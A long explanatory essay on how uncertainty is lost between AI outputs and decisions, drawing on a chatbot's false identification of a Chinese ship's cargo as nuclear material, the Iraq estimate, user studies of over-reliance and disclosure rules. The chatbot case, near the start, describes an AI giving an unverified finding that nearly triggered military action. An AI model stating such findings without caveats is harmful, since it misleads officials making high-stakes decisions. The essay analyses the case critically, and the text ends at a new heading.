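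Four sources told CNN that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air before officials looked more closely at the report. The officials then discovered that the analyst had used a chatbot and that it had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship sailed on. One source called the report "entirely false". CNN also quotes the remark that it "almost started a war", though accounts differ on whether the same person made both comments.

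The second use of AI probably did as much harm as the first. A chatbot's answer on an analyst's screen is recognizable as one, and a colleague who saw it there might have asked what it was based on. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* notes that the finished report was formatted like any other and that commanders treated it as accurate. They had some reason to, because a standard format normally means that the content has been through the usual work.

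A report's format becomes a weaker sign of careful work once software can produce the format without the work. Suppose ordinary reports are right 95% of the time, unchecked chatbot findings are right 60% of the time, and one report in ten is an unchecked chatbot finding. A reader who can't tell them apart should expect any report to be right 91.5% of the time. The reader will then trust the chatbot's findings far too much and, because of them, trust careful analysts' reports slightly too little.

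The accounts also differ on how the chatbot got its material. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* describes the analyst feeding it the mix of classified and open information, while Ynetnews and The Maritime Executive describe the system as combining or drawing on the sources itself. The analyst could have disclosed the inputs in the report after choosing them, but might not have known what they were if the chatbot fetched them.

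CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the tool was a commercial chatbot or a government system. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones, so knowing which kind was used might not explain the error. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that it is unclear which checks, if any, the report went through and whether the analyst knew of the error. The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN.

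Nobody has reported whether the chatbot expressed any doubt. If it did, the analyst or the reformatting removed it. If it stated the finding without caveats, even a perfect system for passing on caveats would have delivered the same false report. That system could still have passed on the origin of the claim, which was enough to stop the operation once officials learned of it.

The introduction to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says an analyst misidentified the material, while most other accounts of the case blame the chatbot. Both descriptions are fair, since the chatbot produced the finding and the analyst put it into an official report.

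### The Minab school

Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate the ship case and a much deadlier one, a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The strike killed almost 200 children and adults in February, according to *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report. The article also cites earlier CNN reporting that US commanders had disregarded a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date. According to CNN, the investigation's initial findings suggested that old information was used to prepare the target list.

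It has not been established that AI played a role in selecting the school. The senators' letter cites "public reports" that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure. People compiling a target list by hand can include old data, and software that later reads the list would reproduce the error without having selected the target.

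CNN describes a failure to act on the date of the data. An entry in a target list can stay the same for years while the use of the building changes. If the list shows a location and a category but not when someone last checked them, an entry from last week looks the same as one from ten years ago.

Commanders approving a strike can read a warning and disregard it, or miss it because it is in a system they don't open. If they disregarded it, an investigator should ask who overruled it and why. If they missed it, questioning them would achieve little, and the remedy is to connect the systems so that an objection to an entry appears wherever the entry does.

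### The Iraq estimate and its public version

Organisations removed doubt from their reports before they had AI. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies completed the classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes that later led to Directive 203. Within days they published a shorter version, about a week before Congress voted to authorise war. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two documents in a 2004 report.

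| Classified estimate | Public version |
|---|---|
| Introduced major conclusions with "we judge" or "we assess" | Stated many of them as facts |
| Admitted to little specific information about Iraq's stockpile of chemical weapons | Left out the admission |
| Recorded Air Force intelligence's disagreement about the purpose of Iraq's drones | Left out the disagreement |
| Named the agencies that disagreed about the purpose of Iraq's aluminium tubes | Attributed the disagreement to "some" specialists |

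The last change is easy to overlook because the public version did mention a dispute. But it attributed the dissent to "some specialists", so readers could not tell that the dissenters included the Energy Department, whose experts knew more than anyone else in the US government about the centrifuges that Iraq supposedly wanted the tubes for. Unlike the merged flood display, which hides a disagreement between models, this wording disclosed the disagreement but hid how much weight one side deserved.

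The committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public. The editors chose to make the cuts, but they may not have meant to mislead, since an editor might delete "we judge" just to tighten a sentence. The committee also found that most of the classified version's main judgments were overstated or unsupported by the intelligence, so restoring the caveats wouldn't have made the estimate right. A faithful summary would have shown readers more of the doubt, but still less than the evidence warranted.

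### Why people remove doubt

CNN's sources most often mention time pressure. Veteran intelligence officials said that AI is increasing the pressure on analysts to produce and distribute intelligence quickly, and that younger analysts who are used to the tools may trust them too readily. "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," one source said. Another said the ship was not an isolated case.

Policy at the time pushed in the same direction. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced a strategy to give AI tools to about three million military and civilian staff. He promised to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". The senators object that the agencies put acceleration ahead of governance. But the tools don't have to have this effect. If an analyst can draft a report in one hour instead of four, she can spend the other three hours checking it,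 as long as her managers don't fill that time with more reports.

Readers also reward definite answers. If a supervisor gives full credit for a correct flat statement, none for a wrong one, and half for any hedged estimate, an analyst who thinks a flood is 70% likely will score higher on average by writing "it will flood". Benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know" create nearly the same incentive for language models.

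Fear of blame can give officials a reason to leave a forecast's probability out of the record, even when their decisions are sound. Suppose an official correctly follows the town's rule by keeping the river road open whenever the forecast chance of flooding is 9%. If she does this on 20 separate occasions, there is an 85% chance that the road floods at least once. At the inquiry, a record that includes the 9% forecast would show that she was warned, while a record with only the word "open" would make her look as surprised as everyone else.

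Fear of blame can also produce too many caveats. A supplier that might be sued for a missed flood can attach the same page of warnings to every forecast. Readers will soon skip that page and miss the important line about the gauge that stopped reporting.

### The case for brevity

A commander with aircraft in the air doesn't have time to read an annex on sources. Every line of qualification takes time from other decisions, and delay can be as dangerous as error when a ship is about to leave the area. A staff officer's job is to decide what the commander needs, so she fails at it if she passes on everything. This is a good argument against long records, and people will work around any safeguard that ignores it.

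Time pressure doesn't justify removing the doubt altogether. The ship report needed only a line such as "A chatbot identified the cargo, and nobody has checked," which takes a few seconds to read. Officials eventually found time to look into the report before the boarding, so doing the same check at the start would have taken little effort and spared them everything in between.

A staff officer with room for one caveat can choose it by asking whether it could change the decision, which is also the test for whether a missing fact is worth asking about. The missing gauge reading could change the decision about the warehouse but not the one about the road, so the right short version depends on who will read it. This works for a briefing to one person, but when a report circulates across a whole military, its writer can't foresee all the decisions readers will use it for. The short version then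 needs a link to the full record that works for people with different levels of clearance.

### Keeping the record attached

The simplest protection against bad summaries is to have software copy the likelihood, data time, assumptions and expiry unchanged, while a language model or an assistant writes only the prose. The prose may still say "will flood", but the 70% likelihood will be beside it, and a reader who notices the mismatch can ask about it.

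The county can also test each step between the model and the official notice. Staff could pick 50 past records that contained an expiry time and check whether it is still there after each step. If it appears in all 50 records after the ranking, 48 after the threshold, 19 after the summary and 18 on the official notice, the summary is the step to repair. The same count for the missing gauge or the dam might identify a different step. The work is tedious, but staff can do it without access to the models or a theory of why people leave information out.

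Deliberate removal needs a different safeguard. Editors sometimes have good reasons to cut a caveat, such as protecting an informant, so forbidding cuts would be a mistake. The software can instead keep the earlier version and record who made the cut and why. An investigator could then tell a careless edit from a calculated one, which isn't possible from the two published versions of the Iraq estimate alone.

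In the ship case, the senators want professional standards that would keep AI-generated errors out of every intelligence report the agencies distribute. No standard can do that, just as none can eliminate human error, and an agency that claimed to have succeeded would again be hiding uncertainty. A more realistic rule would require someone to trace the decisive claim back to its original evidence before forces move. According to CNN's sources, the military has no single set of requirements for verifying AI-generated information, and different parts of it use different tools under different rules.

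Labelling AI-assisted reports is easier, but the wording of the label matters. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million defence staff used the department's platform, GenAI.mil, within five months. If most documents soon carry the label "prepared with AI", readers won't be able to tell whether a chatbot corrected a report's spelling or supplied its central finding. They could tell from a more specific label, such as "AI identified the cargo".

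## What people do when they are shown uncertainty

A label such as "AI identified the cargo" is useful only if it changes what readers do. Ideally, they follow the system when it is likely to be right and override it when it is likely to be wrong.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Suppose three officers each receive the same 100 recommendations about whether to close a road, and 80 of the recommendations are right:

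| Officer | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80 |
| Beth | 70 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 85 |
| Clare | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 65 |

Beth and Clare both follow 75 recommendations, so counting how often they agree with the system would not distinguish them. But Beth does better than the system, while Clare would do better to follow it blindly, as Ana does.

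A questionnaire about trust might not distinguish Beth from Clare either, because they could agree equally with statements such as "I can rely on this system". People can also distrust a system and follow its advice anyway because they have no time to check. To measure reliance, researchers need to know which advice was wrong and what people did with it.

Even a sensible person will sometimes follow wrong advice. If advice is 90% likely to be right and she can't check it, she should usually follow it, even though it will be wrong one time in ten. A fairer test of her judgment is whether she follows advice less often when it is less likely to be right.

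### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for letting an AI replace one's own reasoning. In their experiments at the University of Pennsylvania, participants worked on puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, and they could consult a chatbot. The researchers had altered the chatbot to give wrong answers at random about half the time, according to *Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026).

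PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people in the first study opened the chatbot on more than half of the puzzles, then followed over 90% of its correct answers and about 80% of its wrong ones. People working alone got about 46% of the puzzles right. With access to the chatbot, people got 71% right when its answer was correct and 31% right when it was wrong.

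Anyone who followed a wrong answer got the puzzle wrong, so accuracy after reading a wrong answer can't have been much above 20%. The 31% therefore probably includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat, which would mean that reading a wrong answer lowered accuracy by more than 15 points. Yet people with access to this very unreliable chatbot averaged about 51%, slightly more than people without it. A manager who looked only at average accuracy would conclude that the chatbot helped and miss how often people followed its mistakes.

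Access to the chatbot also made people more confident in their answers, even when its advice was wrong. In an article from Wharton Executive Education (2026), Nave contrasts cognitive surrender with using a calculator, where the person still directs the reasoning. People who surrender adopt the AI's decision as their own without noticing, as many of the analysts in Anthropic's farm-programme study seem to have done. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. A trust score can therefore help predict over-reliance but doesn't measure it, because people who trust AI more may also accept more of its right answers.

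Following the chatbot may have been reasonable, since participants who took it for an ordinary one may have known that such programs usually solve puzzles like these. The published figures compare right answers with wrong ones rather than hedged answers with confident ones, so they don't show what a warning would have changed.

### What readers can tell from an explanation

A model's probabilities can separate its right answers from its wrong ones much better than people reading those answers can. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* with 301 people in the United States, recruited online. Each participant read a model's answers to 40 exam or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from its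 token probabilities and did not show to participants.

| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers could barely tell good answers from bad ones, scoring close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated the models' accuracy.

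Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants lowered their estimates when the model hedged. But they also gave higher estimates to longer explanations, even though the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Explanations may also discourage checking. Rollwagen and colleagues showed 16 nurses and shift planners six AI suggestions for changing a rota, with and without a short reason for each. Participants accepted about 4.5 of the six either way. Eye tracking showed that they spent a larger share of their time looking at the advice when it came with reasons, and a smaller share looking at the rota. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that the reasons mainly reassured participants.

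A model could hedge only when its confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the responses whose wording matched the model's confidence. Readers' estimates of how likely the model was to be correct became better calibrated and distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones more reliably, but readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate.

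A likely reason is that the participants had no better information. They gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. With four options, if one answer is 39% likely to be right, the others average about 20% each. Someone who doesn't know the subject should therefore keep the model's answer even if she doubts it. The duty officer is in a better position because she can phone the dam or send someone to look at the river.

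In another experiment, hedging did improve people's answers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine used first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in it, relied less on its wrong answers and answered more accurately. The two experiments' results may differ because people have some medical knowledge of their own, but neither experiment was designed to test that explanation. Based on the medical study, Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* recommends first-person hedges to designers. It also warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire, and advises designers to test them on the system's intended users.

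### Probability words

A hedge is only one way to show uncertainty. The river forecast could appear in at least five forms:

| Format | On the river road |
|---|---|
| Words | The river will probably pass the danger mark |
| Percentage | 70% chance of passing the danger mark |
| Frequency | The river passed the mark after 81 of 112 similar forecasts |
| Interval | 3.62 m to 4.74 m (90%) |
| Colour | Amber |

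Words are the easiest to read and the hardest to interpret consistently. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely" | 84% |
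| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People relied on "most likely" as often as on "I am sure", although "most likely" expresses doubt. They relied on "I'm pretty sure" less than on "I would answer", which expresses no doubt. The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. With so few responses, a gap of 16 points could easily be chance, but the gap between 4% and 84% is too large for that.

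The 4% is also a reason to avoid blunt hedges. People in this test almost never kept an answer marked "I'm not sure", but if such an answer is right 40% of the time and the reader's own guess would be right 20% of the time, she should usually keep it.

Professionals also interpret the same words differently. Sherman Kent found that his colleagues' odds for "serious possibility" ranged from 20% to 80%. These differences matter when the probability is close to the point where the best decision changes. The warehouse owner should move his stock if the chance of a flood is above 60%. "Likely" covers 55% to 80% on Directive 203's scale, so one owner who reads it in the record might take it to mean 58% and leave the stock, while another might take it to mean 75% and move it.

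Printing "likely (70%)" would tell both owners what the writer meant. The number should appear beside the word each time, because a reader who thinks she knows what "likely" means has no reason to look it up in a table at the back.

*Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a review for the US Department of Energy, describes a comparison of probability words with visual symbols among intelligence analysts. The analysts were slightly more sensitive to differences between the words than between the symbols, but their judgments were inconsistent whichever format was used.

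### Frequencies, decimals and traffic lights

Psychologists have long recommended frequencies such as "7 out of 10" because many people find percentages hard to interpret. The evidence on frequencies in AI advice is unclear. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a skin cancer screening experiment by Cao and colleagues in which frequencies helped people adjust their reliance on the AI. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, cite the same experiment but say the evidence that frequencies work better is inconclusive. For the river road, a frequency such as "81 of 112" has the practical advantage of also showing how much experience the forecast is based on.

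Markus and colleagues compared decimals with traffic lights. They asked 104 people, about half of them students, to play customer service staff and pick the right reply to each email from eight templates. An AI ranked the templates and showed either a score or a coloured light beside each. Participants knew that its first choice was right 80% of the time. In two of the ten emails, the right reply was second on the list:

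| Email | Top two scores | Lights | Correct with scores | Correct with lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth | 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 51 of 53 | 43 of 51 |
| Ninth | 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 35 of 53 | 45 of 51 |

The researchers suggest that the red light put people off the right reply to the sixth email, and that the two yellow lights on the ninth showed people that both replies were worth considering. With decimals, one option always has the highest number, which may have drawn people to the wrong reply to the ninth email. But the scores for the sixth email favoured the wrong reply even more strongly, and almost everyone who saw them still chose the right one. The emails probably differed in difficulty, and everyone saw them in the same order. The experiment also had no group that was shown no uncertainty, so it can't show whether either format was better than leaving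 uncertainty out.

Colours hide differences between scores that the designer has grouped under the same colour. The yellow light, for example, covered scores from 0.43 to 0.57.

People's preferences are a poor guide to the best format. Chung and Wark (2016) reviewed older research for the Australian military in *Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support* and found that the displays users liked did not always improve their decisions. In one target identification task, people did worse with both a symbol for uncertainty and a written confidence level than with the symbol alone.

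### Forecast bands

Rollwagen and colleagues showed nurses and planners forecasts of how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. One version showed only a forecast line, another added a shaded band around it, and a third also offered a chart of how the previous month's forecasts had turned out. A note explained that a wider band meant a less certain forecast.

The researchers scored answers from 0 to 1, according to whether participants named the right days and all of them:

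| Question | Line only | With band | With band and past results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which days need action? | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| When is the care forecast least uncertain? | Not asked | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| When is the absence forecast most uncertain? | Not asked | 0.31 | 0.50 |

The participants could read the forecasts but not the uncertainty. When asked which day was most uncertain, many chose the day when the band was highest instead of the day when it was widest. The same mistake on a river chart would lead an officer to think the forecast was least certain when the water was highest.

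This result conflicts with earlier studies that Rollwagen and colleagues cite, in which people understood such bands without an explanation. Their own study is small, and they drew the bands by hand to suit the questions. But they tested people who would use such forecasts, and 12 of the 16 were ward managers or their assistants.

Even participants who understood the band didn't always know what to do about it. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another suggested scheduling spare staff on days when absences were hard to predict. A disclosure record could include that kind of advice. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest trying colour-coded risk categories or written warnings instead of bands, although the mixed results with traffic lights are a reason to test those too.

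### Senior officials in a simulated crisis

Most of these experiments used small decisions with no real consequences. In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) studied people whose decisions can have very serious consequences. The UK's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, commissioned the study from the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI.

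Over seven months from June 2023, the researchers reviewed earlier work and held interviews and focus groups with 30 intelligence analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed a fictional threat to an election. The officials received assessments based on invented results from a plausible AI classification system.

The officials questioned the AI's findings much more than they usually question other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with results from a model nobody could interpret, and they wanted confirmation from sources people could understand. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to work out why. They thought its findings could start an investigation but could not by themselves justify high-stakes action.

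The officials differed in how much they wanted to know. A minority asked how developers had trained and tested the model and how it had performed in the past. Officials with technical knowledge led the discussion, which left others out of parts of it. One of those left out, who knew little about AI, "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision".

Hughes and colleagues therefore propose presenting information in layers. The main assessment should be clear to someone with no technical background, and a technical annex on the system's performance and limits should be available on request. Officials could also attend a short expert briefing just before an important meeting.

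The analyst would turn technical measurements into something an official can use in three steps:

1. **Collect the details.** These include the model's error rates and the origin of its training data.
2. **Reduce them to two ratings.** One covers the model's accuracy and the other its consistency over time.
3. **Combine the two into a single "statistical confidence" rating.** This helps the analyst to choose the probability word and the confidence statement in the assessment.

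This would suit busy readers. One interviewee thought a report had gone wrong if it required any skill to interpret, and the nurses' trouble with a shaded band shows how easily that happens. But the single rating hides useful differences. A model that is right 90% of the time every month could receive the same rating as one that is right 99% of the time in some months and 85% in others. An annex on request helps only readers who suspect they need it, so the main assessment should include any caveat that could change the decision.

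Participants generally thought that most final assessments need only a statement that AI was used. Hughes and colleagues add that some minor uses need no label, and report a concern that details about a tool could lead readers to give the tool too much weight. Such limited disclosure is reasonable when AI has only helped to check a source, but not when it has supplied the central finding, as in the Chinese ship case.

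The exercise is good evidence of what senior officials ask for, but the researchers did not test the layers against another format. They also acknowledge that participants may have behaved differently because they were being watched. The results show what made officials comfortable, but not whether they accepted right findings and rejected wrong ones. The study recommends training to "build their trust" in assessments that use AI, which is a good aim only if the systems deserve that trust. The formal accreditation programme it proposes would help establish whether they do.

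### Does disclosure lower trust?

Kim and colleagues' participants were less confident in the AI when it disclosed uncertainty, but they also answered more accurately. Lower trust is an improvement when the system is wrong. It does harm when it leads people to reject correct advice, and the amount of harm depends on how accurate the system is.

Suppose a general warning on every recommendation reduces the share of wrong advice that people follow from 80% to 60%, and the share of right advice from 95% to 85%. Out of 1,000 recommendations:

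| System | Wrong recommendations no longer followed | Right recommendations no longer followed |
|---|---|---|
| Right 50% of the time | 100 | 50 |
| Right 90% of the time | 20 | 90 |

The warning helps people who use the poor system and harms people who use the good one, if following wrong advice is as bad as rejecting correct advice. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that the models answered correctly only 50% to 63% of the time. Extra doubt could prevent more mistakes in those experiments than it could with a good flood system. An accurate system should therefore attach doubt to particular recommendations, which requires a way to identify the doubtful ones.

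Other evidence suggests that disclosing uncertainty need not reduce trust much. In Rollwagen and colleagues' study, trust scores didn't differ significantly with and without the bands, but a study of 16 people could easily miss a real difference. Dreslin and Baweja describe an experiment in which people lost less trust after an AI failed if it had disclosed its uncertainty beforehand.

Experts who present a forecast may also benefit from showing that it is uncertain. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026) describes a study of two US planning organisations that used the same AI simulation to look 20 years ahead. The researchers conducted 110 interviews and observed the planners at work. In one organisation, planners showed the public detailed 3D scenes as if they were certain to come true, and people stopped seeing a need for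 the planners' judgment. In the other, planners used simpler charts, treated the results as provisional and kept their authority. But the study didn't measure whether either group made better plans. The more cautious planners also withheld detail and limited public involvement in the modelling, which is different from disclosing a probability.

### Does it paralyse decisions?

Seeing the uncertainty band made the nurses and planners less sure of their decisions. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average confidence was 5.00 with the line alone and 3.94 with the band. They were still about as good at identifying the days that needed action. The official who felt unable to decide in the Turing exercise is closer to an example of paralysis, but the stated reason was a lack of knowledge about AI. Neither study counted how many decisions people put off.

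Chung and Wark report that displaying uncertainty slowed down inexperienced users but not experienced ones. They also found that it improved decisions on fairly easy tasks but not on harder ones, so a display that works well in training may be less useful in a crisis.

Some delay is useful. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a study in which 17 people without specialist training thought more carefully about predicted house prices, and relied on the system less, when they saw the uncertainty. Markus and colleagues cite research in which forcing people to stop and think reduced over-reliance, but took more mental effort and made the system less pleasant to use. A good display would therefore make people stop and think only when that might change the outcome. Dreslin and Baweja describe an AI assistant that did this by marking cases on which experts were likely to disagree and giving arguments for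 each side. The experts who used it reviewed a larger share of the contentious cases.

### Do people stop noticing it?

Short experiments can't answer this objection. Markus and colleagues' sessions lasted about 40 minutes, and Steyvers and colleagues' participants judged 40 answers each. A duty officer might see thousands of forecasts over several years.

Attention may fade with repeated use. A few of the nurses and planners didn't notice the AI's explanations even the first time, and one said they felt more confident by the third time. Hughes and colleagues expect officials to ask for less assurance as AI becomes familiar, and suggest that expert briefings may eventually become unnecessary. But familiarity doesn't make a system more accurate, so if officials did ask for less assurance, that would be a reason to check how they were using it.

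The town could use its own logs to check whether officers still use the stated likelihood. Suppose that in the first month officers override 40% of recommendations with a stated likelihood below 60%, and 5% of those above 90%. If they override 5% of both groups a year later, and the forecasts are no better than before, they have probably stopped using the likelihood.

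## Rules that require disclosure and how they are enforced

The river town can log its forecasts to find out how good they are. But its supplier may prefer to leave half of the disclosure record blank, and the town would then need a contract or a law that requires the supplier to complete it.

Lawmakers use "transparency" for two different duties. A documentation duty requires the developer to describe the system's purpose, training data, and accuracy in tests. An output duty requires each recommendation to include its own qualifications. Required text counts as documentation if the developer could have written it before the system was switched on. For a river-forecasting system, the manual can include the fact that the river passed a given level after 81 of 112 similar forecasts, but a warning that the upstream gauge has sent no data since 03:00 has to appear with the forecast itself.

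Documentation helps the council decide whether to buy the system. The officer deciding about the road at 06:00 mostly needs to know how uncertain that particular recommendation is, and few laws require this to be disclosed.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's general law on artificial intelligence sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help select job applicants or control medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 13* gives the current text of the main disclosure duty. The provider (usually the developer) must give the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, instructions for use. These must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and any foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also cover its performance for particular groups of people and the data it needs.

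A provider could print all of this in advance. It covers part of the "assumption" field, since a foreseeable circumstance, such as a change in the dam's release, could make the flood forecasts less accurate. The description of the training and test data also gives some information about sources. But a tested accuracy of 90% isn't the likelihood that today's warning is right, as the screening example showed. The instructions must give the system's expected lifetime, but they don't have to give the horizon of a prediction.

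Article 13 comes closest to an output duty in its first paragraph. It requires a system's operation to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". A regulator could argue that nobody can properly interpret a flood warning that doesn't disclose a failed gauge. The supplier could reply that a page in the manual on how to read the warnings is enough. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72*, gives that reply some support. It describes transparency as something to achieve before a system goes on the market and presents the instructions as the way to achieve it.

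Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers* summarises Article 14 as requiring providers to design systems that people can oversee effectively, and Article 15 as requiring appropriate accuracy and robustness. The regulator probably has a better argument under Article 14. Under that article, the person in charge should be able to interpret the output correctly and stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, which is hard to do without knowing what the system lacked that morning. However, neither article explicitly requires each output to show a likelihood, an assumption or an expiry time.

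None of these duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers (Annex I). The Act also exempts systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have covered the cargo ship report or the Iraq estimate.

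### US health records: a duty withdrawn

American hospitals have been subject to a detailed documentation requirement since January 2025, but it is about to end. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies hospitals' patient record software. Hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so ONC's conditions apply to most of the market.

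According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), developers of certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 "source attributes". These included who built and funded the tool, which patients it was meant for, what data it learned from, how well it performed and its known risks. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that the description had to be in plain language but could be on a separate, linked page.

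The attributes described the tool and were the same for every patient. A nurse who followed the link could learn that developers had trained a sepsis model at three hospitals, but not that the model had calculated a patient's score that night without a blood count.

ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (December 2024) urged doctors and nurses to tell their managers and software suppliers, "show me the source attributes!" A year later ONC proposed to remove them, and it published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. The rule, which takes effect on 28 December, removes the source attributes for predictive tools and for tools based on clinical guidelines. It also removes a duty to manage the risks of predictive tools.

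ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the rule, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) explains that, for the final rule, ONC relied on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the attributes.

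ONC has a point, because a page that nobody opens protects nobody and still takes work to write and update. But the reports of low use came from the companies that bore the cost, and a count of clinical readers misses the people most likely to use such a page. If one pharmacist on a hospital's purchasing committee reads that a model was never tested on children, and the hospital therefore keeps it off the children's ward, the page has helped protect thousands of patients even if the hospital's other 999 clinicians never see it. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements as they were, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026), which suggests that some buyers valued them.

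The savings are also hard to determine. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports an official estimate of more than $1.5 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, which drops 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven. ONC expects developers to invest their savings instead of cutting prices, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

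Developers may continue to publish the attributes, and hospitals can demand them in contracts. A large hospital group will probably get them, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may not know what to ask for now that no official list applies.

### The FDA and the right to be left alone

Disclosure helps a developer avoid regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under a 2016 law, decision-support software for health professionals that meets four criteria is not a medical device and needs no FDA clearance. The fourth criterion is that professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

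*Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026), guidance dated 29 January 2026, recommends how to meet that criterion. Most of the advice concerns documentation: the intended patients, the inputs the software needs, how developers built and tested it, and where it might perform poorly. But the guidance also recommends that the output itself give the professional relevant facts about the patient and any "knowns/unknowns", such as "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values". This covers the "missing information" field. The guidance doesn't call for a likelihood or for the assumptions behind a particular recommendation.

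Whether FDA regulates a program that predicts a patient's risk depends partly on how soon the predicted event would occur. FDA does not intend to regulate a program that predicts the risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, if the program meets the other criteria. If the same program predicts a heart attack or stroke in the next 24 hours, FDA treats it as a device, because a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. The 2022 guidance excluded urgent decisions under a different criterion. The 2026 version moved the exclusion to the criterion on independent review, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

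It is sensible for FDA to review software when nobody has time to read its explanation, because the explanation can't protect the patient and the software has to be tested beforehand. The weakness is that software meeting all four criteria for exemption escapes this review, so no official checks in advance whether the disclosures that earned the exemption are true. FDA's guidance is also not binding, and developers may satisfy the law in other ways.

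### Intelligence and the armed forces

Directive 203 still has the most complete requirements for what an output must disclose. British intelligence analysts likewise have to give a likelihood and a confidence rating, with reasons.

Neither country has a public standard specifically for AI in finished assessments. In its April 2024 study of senior officials, the Alan Turing Institute called for more guidance and training on the uncertainty that AI adds. According to the UK government's *AI will be key to future national security decision making*, the deputy prime minister promised to "carefully consider" the findings, a promise that commits the government to very little. Classified guidance may have followed, but no known public rule has turned the recommendations into duties.

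CNN's sources on the cargo ship case warned, according to The Maritime Executive, that the US military has no standardised joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when staff identify and select targets. A command can therefore receive a report that another command checked under its own rules and be unable to tell what the check involved.

### What AI companies ask of their models

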